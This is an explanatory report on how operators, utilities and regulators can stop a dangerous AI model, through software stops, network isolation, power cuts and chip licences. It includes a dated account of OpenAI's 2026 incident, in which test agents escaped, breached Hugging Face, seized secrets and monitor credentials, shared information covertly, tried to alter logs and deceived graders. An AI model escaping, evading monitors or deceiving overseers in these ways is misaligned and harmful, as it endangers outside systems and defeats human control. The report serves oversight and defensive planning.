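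Some commercial products for stopping agents combine several of these steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends having agents lock themselves if they lose contact with the stop mechanism. It also suggests quarantining a session as a milder option, which suspends a task without ending it. Staff can then undo unfinished changes to a file or database and let the work resume. This works for systems the operator controls, but staff can't undo an email that someone has already read.

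OpenAI took more than a week to stop the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. By 23 July the company had reports that all work involving that family of models had ended, and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. A day later it shut down another, low-traffic checkpoint from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed. To lock down the weights, it moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys. The model had no customers. If it had been public, partners would have had to shut down their copies too.

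### When the control plane fails

Staff usually carry out a stop through the control plane, which may be down when they need it. OpenAI's control planes failed on 11 December 2024, in an outage unrelated to any dangerous model. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the company was running hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing jobs across many machines. That afternoon it installed a new monitoring service that made every machine in a cluster send demanding queries to the control plane. Each query required more processing in a larger cluster. In most of the large clusters, thousands of machines sent these queries at once and the control plane collapsed. The company had tested the service on a smaller cluster without problems.

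Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, just as the first customers noticed trouble. They only had to remove the new service, but they needed the control plane to do that, and it was too overloaded to respond. They tried three approaches in parallel: shrinking the clusters, blocking the network route that carried the queries, and adding more control-plane servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm, 80 minutes after they had identified the cause, and the last at 7:38 pm, almost four and a half hours after. The blog Surfing Complexity compares this to Facebook's 2021 outage, in which the failure also broke tools that the engineers needed for the repair.

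If the engineers had been trying to stop a model, the same fault would have locked them out. The model's copies would not necessarily have stopped by themselves, because the machines that answer requests can largely run without the control plane. Customers lost service mainly because the programs could no longer look up each other's addresses. The accident in effect cut off access to the model, but it may have left many copies loaded and running.

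Afterwards OpenAI promised emergency access to the control plane under any circumstances, which would help in stopping a model. It also promised to make its services less dependent on the control plane. That is good for reliability, but more copies of a model would keep running if the control plane failed, so a way to stop them from outside the cluster becomes more important.

### Why closing one site may only move the load

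Large services normally send requests to another site when one fails. In the December 2024 outage, OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected clusters 11 minutes after they found the cause. This practice also makes it harder to stop a model by closing a single site. Suppose a model runs at three equal sites, each 60% busy. If one closes, the other two can take over its work and run at 90%, and customers may notice nothing. If the sites were 70% busy, the remaining two would need 105% of their capacity, so the closure would act as a mild throttle, making some requests wait or fail.

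Differences between chips make this harder, since a developer must prepare its software for each type. Anthropic has already done much of that work. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) describes the company's "multi-platform approach", which uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Closing one supplier's site would not necessarily stop a model that Anthropic has prepared for the other two suppliers' chips.

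Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Network delays are a serious obstacle when machines at several sites work on one job, as in some training runs. They matter much less for inference, because each copy of the model answers its own requests and rarely exchanges data with copies elsewhere. Closing one site could therefore delay a training run for weeks but interrupt the finished model for only a few minutes.

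To stop the model, the operator has to remove it from routing at every site before closing any site, then check that no other site has started extra copies to compensate. The operator also has to run the same check on partners' platforms, since customers who lose one route will look for another.

### What a stop costs

Idle chips still cost money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus for $1.25 billion a month. In a 30-day month, leaving all of that capacity idle for a day would waste about $42 million. The capacity has since grown, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. An idle day would then waste about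 $103 million. Anthropic also has to pay for most of its capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use it.

Stopping one model should waste far less than this, because other work can use the chips. If the model used 40% of the original Colossus capacity and other jobs soon filled half of that, 20% of the capacity would sit idle, costing about $8 million a day. This is a strong financial reason to prefer an inference stop to closing a site.

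Lost sales may cost more than rent. According to Infobae, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $127 million a day across all its products. The share a stop would put at risk depends on how many customers accept a substitute and how many leave for a competitor. Restarting also takes time. If 10,000 copies each had to load 1 TB of weights from storage that delivers 10 Tbit/s in total, loading would take more than two hours. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2024, when many services tried to download what they needed at once and kept some clusters from recovering.

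The harm to customers depends on how long the stop lasts and what they use the model for. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for British businesses, gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent handles all the checks and paperwork for new clients. The firm could manage without it for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Essential services have less time. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. They also note that companies find it easier to withdraw a model before others have built on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. By contrast, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

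### Fallback plans

A developer that has prepared substitutes can stop a model sooner, because customers depend on it less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that safety-critical customers keep access through an allowlist or switch to an earlier model, ordinary software without AI, or human staff. They want contracts to require such plans and the developer to contact these customers first. A hospital, for example, might agree that its staff will sort incoming messages by hand whenever the model is unavailable.

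Each substitute has limits. An allowlist leaves the model running, and an attacker may break into an account that is on it. In another invented case in *Deployment corrections*, the developer considers keeping some trusted customers connected but decides against it for this reason. An older model may handle less text at once, so products that send it long documents could fail. Switching to another provider works well for one customer, but that provider may not have enough capacity if everyone switches on the same day. Customers should test a substitute under realistic load before relying on it.

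Contracts seldom protect customers against a stop. Anthropic's standard terms, which NEPIC quotes, let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the resulting losses. NEPIC advises businesses to keep AI out of processes that cannot be interrupted and to use older models where they are good enough, since governments are more likely to act against the newest. It adds that hosting a model in Britain offers no protection, because a foreign provider can still shut the service down remotely.

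Such terms are hard on customers, but they remove one reason for a developer to delay. A developer that owes large penalties for every hour offline also has a motive to bring a dangerous model back too early. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt emergencies from service-level promises and settle customers' refunds in advance. They also mention shared insurance, of a kind shipowners use, which could cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. Such a pool would need rules to stop companies from relying on it without paying their share.

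### How much evidence to wait for

The main argument for stopping early also supports letting a single person stop a model. The company can restart the model later, but nobody can recall a pathogen design, for example, once someone has passed it on. Automated systems can also do damage faster than people can meet to discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty software lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012.

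OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this argument. On 27 June, more than a week before the agents got out, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping one test run would have caused very little disruption, and no customer would have noticed.

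Anthropic argued against withdrawing a whole model in June, when it objected to the government's order. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had confirmed that other public models could do the same thing, and argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in a high bar for withdrawing models. Its point about other models is still a good one, because withdrawing one model removes little danger if people can get the same help from another.

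Frequent stops on weak evidence cause their own problems. Staff who see many false alarms begin to treat every alarm as false, and customers move to less cautious companies. O'Brien and colleagues note that in cybersecurity it is sometimes better to watch an intruder before reacting, to learn what the intruder wants and how to keep them out. Waiting seems unwise with an agent that can copy credentials in seconds.

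These two cases differ mostly in what the stop would have cost. A stop is worthwhile if the probability that it prevents the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose the harm would be $10 billion. If a day without a major model costs $100 million in total, stopping it for a day is worthwhile at a probability above 1%. If pausing a single test run costs $10,000, a probability above one in a million is enough. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such probabilities well, but the costs differ so much that the test run would still be easier to justify stopping even if the estimates were far off.

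By the same numbers, false alarms can make a stop cost more than the harm it is meant to prevent. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, pausing a test run at every alarm costs $10 million for each real incident, far less than a harm of $10 billion. Stopping the whole model for a day at every alarm would cost $100 billion for each real incident, ten times the harm. Without making this calculation, O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown.

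A company can also decide in advance how much to stop. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company judged in August that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level, and gave this as one of the reasons for its first safety pause. For individual agents, Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule suits a test run or a single agent, where an unnecessary pause does little harm. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the rule would need a gentler first step, such as removing the model's access to outside tools while staff investigate.

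## Stopping a site through its network, chips or electricity

The measures described so far need working software and a company willing to use it. Every copy also needs a network connection, a working chip and electricity, and someone can still cut off any of these if an intruder has taken over the control plane or nobody trusts the record of where the copies are. These cuts are imprecise. Opening a circuit breaker, for example, stops everything on that circuit, including any other models.

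### Isolating the network

Staff isolate a site by closing its outside connections while leaving the machines running. They can change settings on the routers at the edge of the site, which takes seconds or minutes, or unplug the fibre-optic cables, which takes as long as someone needs to get to them. Customers lose access to the model at once, and agents on the site can no longer attack outside systems or send weights out. If a thief were copying a 1 TB file at 10 Gbit/s and staff isolated the site after five minutes, the thief would have 375 GB of the file.

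Isolating a site by cutting its outside connections leaves the model running, and its agents can still reach other machines inside the site. They could delete logs or take over more accounts. When OpenAI's agents took over an internal package server in July 2026, cutting the outside connections alone would not have removed them from it. A training run whose machines are all on one site could also continue for days. Isolation therefore works best as a way to limit harm while staff prepare an inference stop. It is easy to reverse and, unlike a power cut, preserves the contents of the machines' memory for investigators.

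Cutting the network also locks out engineers who work remotely. At a rented site, many of them work for a different company and may be in another city. During its 2021 outage, Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres because they couldn't reach the equipment over the network. An operator can avoid this by leaving open the separate management link for stop commands described earlier. If that link were limited to 1 Mbit/s, it would still be ample for text commands, but a thief would need about 93 days to send 1 TB through it.

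Isolation fails if staff miss a connection. Large sites typically have private lines to the company's other sites, and cables from several carriers so that one broken cable doesn't take them offline. The chillers and pumps may have their own network, and the site may have a satellite or mobile link for emergencies. The operator needs a list of all these connections and a rehearsal to check it. The rehearsal also shows which internal tools stop working without an outside service, such as one that handles logins.

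### Switching off the power inside the building

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off, a button or panel that disconnects the equipment from both the grid supply and the backup batteries. It is mainly there to protect people from fire and electric shock. Pressing it stops all computing in the room within a fraction of a second, and if the circuit is purely electrical, no software can override it. But a gigawatt site has many rooms, so the operator would need either people at many buttons or one circuit that triggers them all. An intruder or a careless technician could also set off that single circuit.

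The operator can also cut power to a small part of a site. A centralised backup unit in a data centre typically serves 2 to 5 MW, according to *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American power grids. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power for about 440,000 chips in June 2026, or roughly 2.15 kW per chip. If its power supply were divided into blocks of that size, each would power about 900 to 2,300 chips. Staff who knew which block powered the chips running the suspect copies could switch it off and leave more than 99% of the site running.

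The model's weights stay on the drives when the power is cut. When the power returns, the control plane may restart every copy that was running. To prevent this, staff should first restore power only to the storage and the control plane, and block the model there before turning the accelerators back on.

A sudden power cut mostly damages data. Files that a program was writing may be corrupted, and a training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint. If a run that occupied all of Colossus 2 saved its progress every hour, a cut would on average waste half an hour of computing, worth about $400,000 at the site's capital cost of $20 million a day. Some hardware also fails, because parts that have run for months without a break don't always start again. If this happened to 0.5% of a cluster's 25,000 machines, technicians would have 125 to repair.

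A cut is more dangerous for the hardware if it stops the cooling but leaves the computing equipment running. Chips stop producing heat as soon as they lose power, but densely packed racks that keep running without cooling can overheat within minutes. In an orderly shutdown, staff therefore stop the cooling last, after saving work, ending the jobs and switching off the computing equipment.

Cutting the power erases whatever was only in memory: the tasks the model was working on, encryption keys, and any program that an agent ran without saving it. This evidence matters most when the logs are incomplete, as they were when an agent at Anthropic deleted other people's jobs. Copying all of the memory first is rarely practical. The 25,000 machines in the earlier example hold about 38 million GB of accelerator memory, which would take eight and a half hours to copy at a combined 10 Tbit/s. Copying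 one machine's memory over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes only about 20 minutes, so investigators should choose a few machines, copy their memory while the site is isolated, and then let staff cut the power.

### Why a grid cut may not stop the computing

A utility can disconnect a site by opening the breakers on its supply lines, often remotely and within seconds. But companies design data centres to keep running through a power cut. When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the machines to batteries almost instantly. The batteries last long enough for a generator to start, and the generator can run for as long as it has fuel. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries to power the machines until a diesel engine takes over.

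On 10 July 2024, a part failed on a 230 kV power line in Virginia, and automatic switches repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. This caused six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds, during which the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid. NERC found that the data centres' own protection systems, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected this load by switching to backup power. Some of these systems count disturbances and, typically after three in one minute, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third voltage drop and stayed off for hours.

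Grid operators saw 1,500 MW of demand disappear when the data centres switched to backup power, but there may have been little disruption inside the buildings. According to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an engineer who works on power systems at Amazon, a data centre that switches to backup in this way keeps computing without losing a transaction. If a government ordered a utility to cut off a site with full backup, the model would therefore keep running. To stop it, the order would also have to cover the generators and their fuel, as would any order under a UK proposal to let the government shut data centres.

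SpaceXAI's Memphis sites are especially hard to stop by cutting grid power because they have not relied on the grid alone. In 2024 the company began running the first Colossus partly on gas turbines brought to the site, because the grid connection could not yet supply enough power. It also installed large Tesla batteries. For Colossus 2, it placed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Cutting all power would therefore require the electricity utility, the gas supplier and whoever runs the turbines to act across two states.

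Even a small on-site power supply can keep many copies of a model running. If turbines supplied only a quarter of Colossus 2's power, the site could still run nearly 14,000 of the 55,000 copies it had room for in mid-2026, at eight chips per copy. Batteries last longer if the operator shuts down most of the site. Epoch AI assumes by default that a site like this one needs 1.4 times its IT power at peak, or about 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 in late November. A hypothetical 500 MWh battery would run the whole site for 17 minutes, or 50 MW of it for ten hours.

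### What a sudden cut does to the grid

Power generation has to match demand at every moment. When a large user suddenly disconnects, generators produce too much power for a while, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. In the 2024 event, the frequency reached 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and the voltage peaked at 7% above normal. Neither change was large enough to endanger the grid, but operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

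Cutting power to New Carlisle would be a somewhat smaller shock. Epoch AI now assumes that an Amazon site needs about 1.2 times its IT power at peak, which gives 1,245 MW for the whole facility. The general factor of 1.3 in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about 1,350 MW. Sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, so a cut would usually remove less than either figure.

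| Event or site | Load lost, or at risk (MW) |
|---|---|
| Virginia, 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 |
| Virginia, 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 |
| New Carlisle at full capacity | About 1,245 |
| New Carlisle at typical use | About 750–1,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin at full capacity, planned for 2028 | About 2,700 |

If frequency rises in proportion to the lost load, disconnecting New Carlisle at full capacity would raise it by about 0.04 Hz. The grid has already withstood a larger rise.

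Local voltage is a bigger worry, as 22 July 2026 showed. A mechanical failure took a power line in Northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, the loss of that load disturbed the voltage so much that another 1,099 MW dropped off the grid. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows. But cutting off one site may cause its neighbours to drop off the grid too, and they will probably keep computing on backup power.

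A gradual shutdown avoids most of this. A site that reduces its load by 100 MW a minute takes about 12 minutes to shed 1,245 MW. Stopping a model through software requires the same care, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones. Ending 25,000 copies in the same second could remove hundreds of megawatts, so the operator should end them in groups, or at least call the grid operator first. Restarting also needs a schedule. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warned that an uncontrolled return of large loads could cause another disturbance.

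Regulators have begun to collect the information that such a schedule requires. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued in May, set out seven actions for utilities and grid operators. These include finding out how fast each data centre can reduce and increase its load, when it switches to backup power, at what voltage it reconnects, and whether it does AI training, inference or something else. They also include setting up channels for giving each data centre instructions. The actions are voluntary, although grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August. For someone trying to stop a model, the most useful action may be setting up one of these channels to the site's control room and testing it.

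On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory reliability standards for such loads by the end of the year. The first set won't require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances; PJM expects that requirement in 2027. NERC's draft criteria would require companies to register sites of 20 MW or more, according to Power Magazine, so the rules would also cover sites far smaller than the largest AI ones.

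### What the Texas law allows

Texas has given its grid operator more control over large electricity users than most states have. The legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, after the growth of data centres raised fears of power shortages. The law's connection standards cover new or expanded sites above 75 MW in the area run by ERCOT, the operator of most of the state's grid. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have a utility tell a site with large backup generators to either run them or use less electricity.

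That choice makes sense in a shortage, since either response frees up power for homes. But it does little to stop a model, because the site can comply by starting its generators and computing as before. The law also applies only in energy emergencies, so ERCOT can't use these powers just because a model is dangerous.

A separate part of the law requires utilities to install any equipment needed to cut a large user's load when they are already cutting off other customers. This requirement took effect on 20 June 2025 but applies only to loads connected after 31 December 2025, according to the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025). Satellite images suggest that the first two buildings at Abilene were fully operating by September 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they may be exempt. The law also sets up a paid programme in which sites volunteer to reduce their load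 with at least 24 hours' notice, which is far too slow for an emergency with a model.

The state's utility commission has since written detailed rules. In July 2026 it approved requirements, effective 1 August, for data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances (DiGangi, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, 2026). In September it adopted the connection standards, after softening them since March by dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to reach their power milestones (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). The governor had ordered a pause on new data-centre connections in August while the state audited 474 GW of requests.

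The commission's strictest decision so far concerns a 260 MW AI data centre beside a wind farm. Under an order of 23 July 2026, the site must be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, if necessary by opening a physical breaker. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the developer, Crusoe, and the planned operator said forcing the whole site offline was disproportionate. The commission disagreed and barred the site from receiving payment for these cuts.

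This order shows that a regulator can require a large AI site to have a working disconnection procedure. But the order could also make the computing harder to stop, because sites may now need enough backup power to run off the grid for a meaningful period. Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, raised this possibility with Utility Dive but called it an untested assumption. Some developers could avoid the grid entirely. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT has said that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside its connection process, although the state may still require them to register.

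Grid operators elsewhere have less power to single out data centres. PJM wanted to make large new users secure extra electricity or have their power cut first. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC rejected that part of the plan in October 2026 and left the order of cuts to the states. PJM did get a register of large users, so it at least knows where they are.

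### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence, a short digital file that an authority has signed with a secret key. A protected part of each chip would check the licence, which would expire after a set time. If the authority refused to renew it, the chip would stop, regardless of what software it was running or who supplied its electricity. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS thinks they need much stronger protection against tampering.

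How quickly the chips stop depends on how long their licences last. If licences last 30 days and renewals are spread evenly, chips keep working for an average of 15 days after the authority stops renewing them. With one-day licences, the average is 12 hours. Daily renewal would be easy, since 440,000 chips would need only about five renewals a second. But with one-day licences, a six-hour failure of the licensing service would stop a quarter of the chips that depend on it.

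Each licence would cover a chip rather than a model, so refusing one would stop every job on that chip. The licensing mechanism would not affect the millions of chips already in use unless their makers could add it through an update. CNAS says countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips included the mechanism. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the licences by buying chips without it.

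Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that was designed to let officials read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Kill switches could also hurt sales, because foreign customers might avoid chips that Washington could turn off. A few days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

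Supporters reply that chipmakers already have some control over modern chips, which accept only firmware that the maker has signed. They add that a licence can be safer than a remote off switch. The chip would accept nothing from the authority except a renewal it had requested, outside experts could review the design, and several organisations could each hold part of the signing key.

These precautions would make it harder for an intruder to issue false licences. They would do less to answer Reber's main point, because an attacker could still stop a large share of the world's AI computing by disabling the licensing service. Licences also add little at a site like New Carlisle, where the US government can give orders directly to the host. Licences would be more useful for controlling chips that smugglers have taken abroad, out of reach of any cooperative host or utility.

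The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location. As introduced, it would also have the government study further security mechanisms, but it wouldn't require chips to stop working when an authorisation runs out, so it wouldn't create operating licences. Chips that report what they run are a separate idea, and are more useful for inspections than for stopping a site.

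### When to shut down a whole site

A site shutdown is better than a software stop when staff can't rely on the software. Agents might hold administrators' rights and keep restarting copies, or engineers might be unable to reach the control plane, as happened at OpenAI in December 2024. The model record might also be so poor that nobody knows which machines to check. Cutting the power stops every copy at the site, including unlisted ones, provided that the batteries and generators are cut off too.

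If the control plane works and staff trust it, shutting down the whole site is usually worse than using the control plane to stop the suspect model. Closing Colossus 2, for example, costs $20 million a day. If the suspect model uses 10% of the site, $18 million of that comes from stopping unrelated work, some of it other companies'. An essential service could lose the AI model it uses because of a fault in a competing company's model.

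The shutdown can be short, though. Six hours without the site would cost about $5 million, and reloading the other models would take additional time. Staff could use those six hours to replace keys and restore a clean control plane, then bring back everything except the suspect model. The shutdown may be worth it if an agent is attacking other systems and a software stop has already failed.

In most emergencies, staff should isolate the network first, because doing so is fast and reversible and preserves evidence. They can then try the software stop through the management link, with a deadline set in advance. If copies of the model are still running at the deadline, staff cut power to the blocks that hold them, or to the whole site if they can't find the copies. Opening the grid breaker is the last resort, for when the company refuses to act or nobody can safely enter the building.

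Shutting down a site can end a model completely only if every copy and every file of its weights is at that site. That could be true of an unreleased model in an isolated research cluster. If several cloud companies offer the model to the public, staff still have to use software to stop the copies running at other sites.

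## Detecting a problem and carrying out a stop: company practice in 2026

Every method of stopping a model, from suspending an account to opening a circuit breaker, depends on someone noticing a problem and deciding to act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to do this with their own models. The steps are an alert, an assessment, a decision, the stop itself, a search for remaining copies and eventually a restart. OpenAI's case is the most detailed because the company published a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute.

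### OpenAI's July incident by date

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face and also entered other firms' systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* puts the number of agents at roughly 700.

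| Date (2026) | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert and assessment | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Partial stop | Staff repairing a crashed internal service find that agents have taken it over, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Restart | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | | Agents gain access to the outside internet |
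| 11–13 July | | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Alert and decision | The monitoring tool raises another alarm; staff begin stopping the tests that evening |
| 20 July | Stop | OpenAI finishes blocking new runs of the test and links the activity to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Stop | Staff report that all work involving the model family has ended |
| 25 July | Stop | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives |
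| 29 July | Search | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint that it had missed |

### Eleven days to detect the escape

The agents had outside access for 11 days before an alarm led OpenAI to stop them. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

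The eleven-day count also favours OpenAI. Agents in other research runs had already got round the limits on internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at around that time. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 54 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the May observation among several signals that the company failed to act on.

Although the monitoring tool worked on 27 June, responders misjudged its alarm. They were right that the activity came from a cybersecurity test, but that didn't make the alarm false. Agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service the day before, which nobody had intended the test to allow. A safer standard would be to call an alarm false only if the activity didn't happen or the test's written rules permitted it.

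Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. In June, responders saw that agents were using the internal service as an improvised message board. But according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or understand the significance of the messages. They were dealing with what looked like a compromised service, when the larger problem was that a group of agents was sharing what it learned from one test run to the next.

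The restart on 7 July was the last good chance to prevent the breach. OpenAI staff had rebuilt the service in under six hours and fixed the weaknesses they had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, a sign that something was still trying to get out. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, agents got out by another route. Before resuming the tests, OpenAI could have had a model try to escape from the repaired environment under close supervision, as Anthropic later asked its testers to do.

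### From the alarm to the last known copy

The alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

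A quick pause could have prevented much of this. The agents gained access to the secrets at 14:43, more than an hour and a half after a pause within an hour of the alarm would have begun. But staff would have needed to know what to pause. The alarm concerned unusual account activity, and OpenAI connected it to the test only later. When the source of an alarm is unclear, it is sensible to pause every run that can reach the affected accounts, then narrow the pause once the source is known.

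OpenAI then widened the stop in steps. Responders ended the active runs of one test and blocked new ones. OpenAI also halted inference in its research clusters for any frontier model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Stopping only the named test would have allowed the same weights to run in other jobs, so the company then stopped the whole model family, followed by its derivatives.

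Nine days passed between 20 July, when the block on the test was complete, and the shutdown of the last known checkpoint. That is slow for a model with no customers or partner platforms. Shutting down a running copy takes seconds, so most of the time probably went on finding the copies and deciding what the stop should cover. OpenAI described the last checkpoint as low-traffic, and a search by usage can easily miss a copy that handles few requests.

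The dates of 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If all work involving the family had ended by the 23rd, no training or inference of the main model should have remained to be stopped two days later. Some jobs may have fallen outside the first definition of the family, or the reports may have been premature. Operators should check the machines to verify any report that all workloads are down.

Stolen credentials and data can also remain a problem after the copies that took them are shut down. In a September reply to OpenAI, Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not told Congress what had happened to the stolen material.

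### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, mainly staff use of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error with rewards). OpenAI left many other runs in which models could use tools unmonitored. The new system covers all such training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

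Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored work. A cluster with 100,000 accelerators running monitored inference would therefore need about 20,000 more.

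Under the 30-minute rule, staff pause an activity unless they can show within that time that the alarm is false. The rule applies to the most severe alerts, which include likely violations of a critical security boundary and page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern, so up to an hour can pass between detection and pause even if everyone follows the rule. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule's main benefit is that someone has to show that continuing is safe.

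Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls this pause automatic, but people still carry it out. OpenAI is working on systems that would terminate a test if the paged staff didn't respond within a short time. It told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Terminating a test after an unanswered page seems a good first step, because it stops the test when nobody responds but leaves the decision to staff when they are available.

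OpenAI is also developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or test. These tools would have helped on 19 July, when responders had to stop many runs of one test. They would help less with the late checkpoint unless staff could also select jobs by the model weights each job was using. That requires the model record described earlier.

The company's revised incident plan is meant to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It will also set the severity levels that trigger each response. The August report does not yet name the roles that will hold these powers. In June, on-call staff had only an advisory role. If one person is to be able to order a stop, each shift needs someone who knows they have that authority, even over an expensive run. At least one of the people who approve a restart should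 come from outside the team whose deadline depends on it.

### Whether the new monitoring would have worked

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems, so an alarm two days after they got out would still fit OpenAI's claim. Even that alarm would have given staff plenty of time to protect Hugging Face.

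The claim is plausible for these models because OpenAI found their working notes highly explicit, even about attempts to deceive the automated graders. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records, but none of the attempts the company observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Other safeguards also did well when OpenAI tried them on records of the incident. One safeguard, which uses a second model to review risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but a monitor that only watches would not have spoiled that measurement, so the test gave little reason for this gap in coverage.

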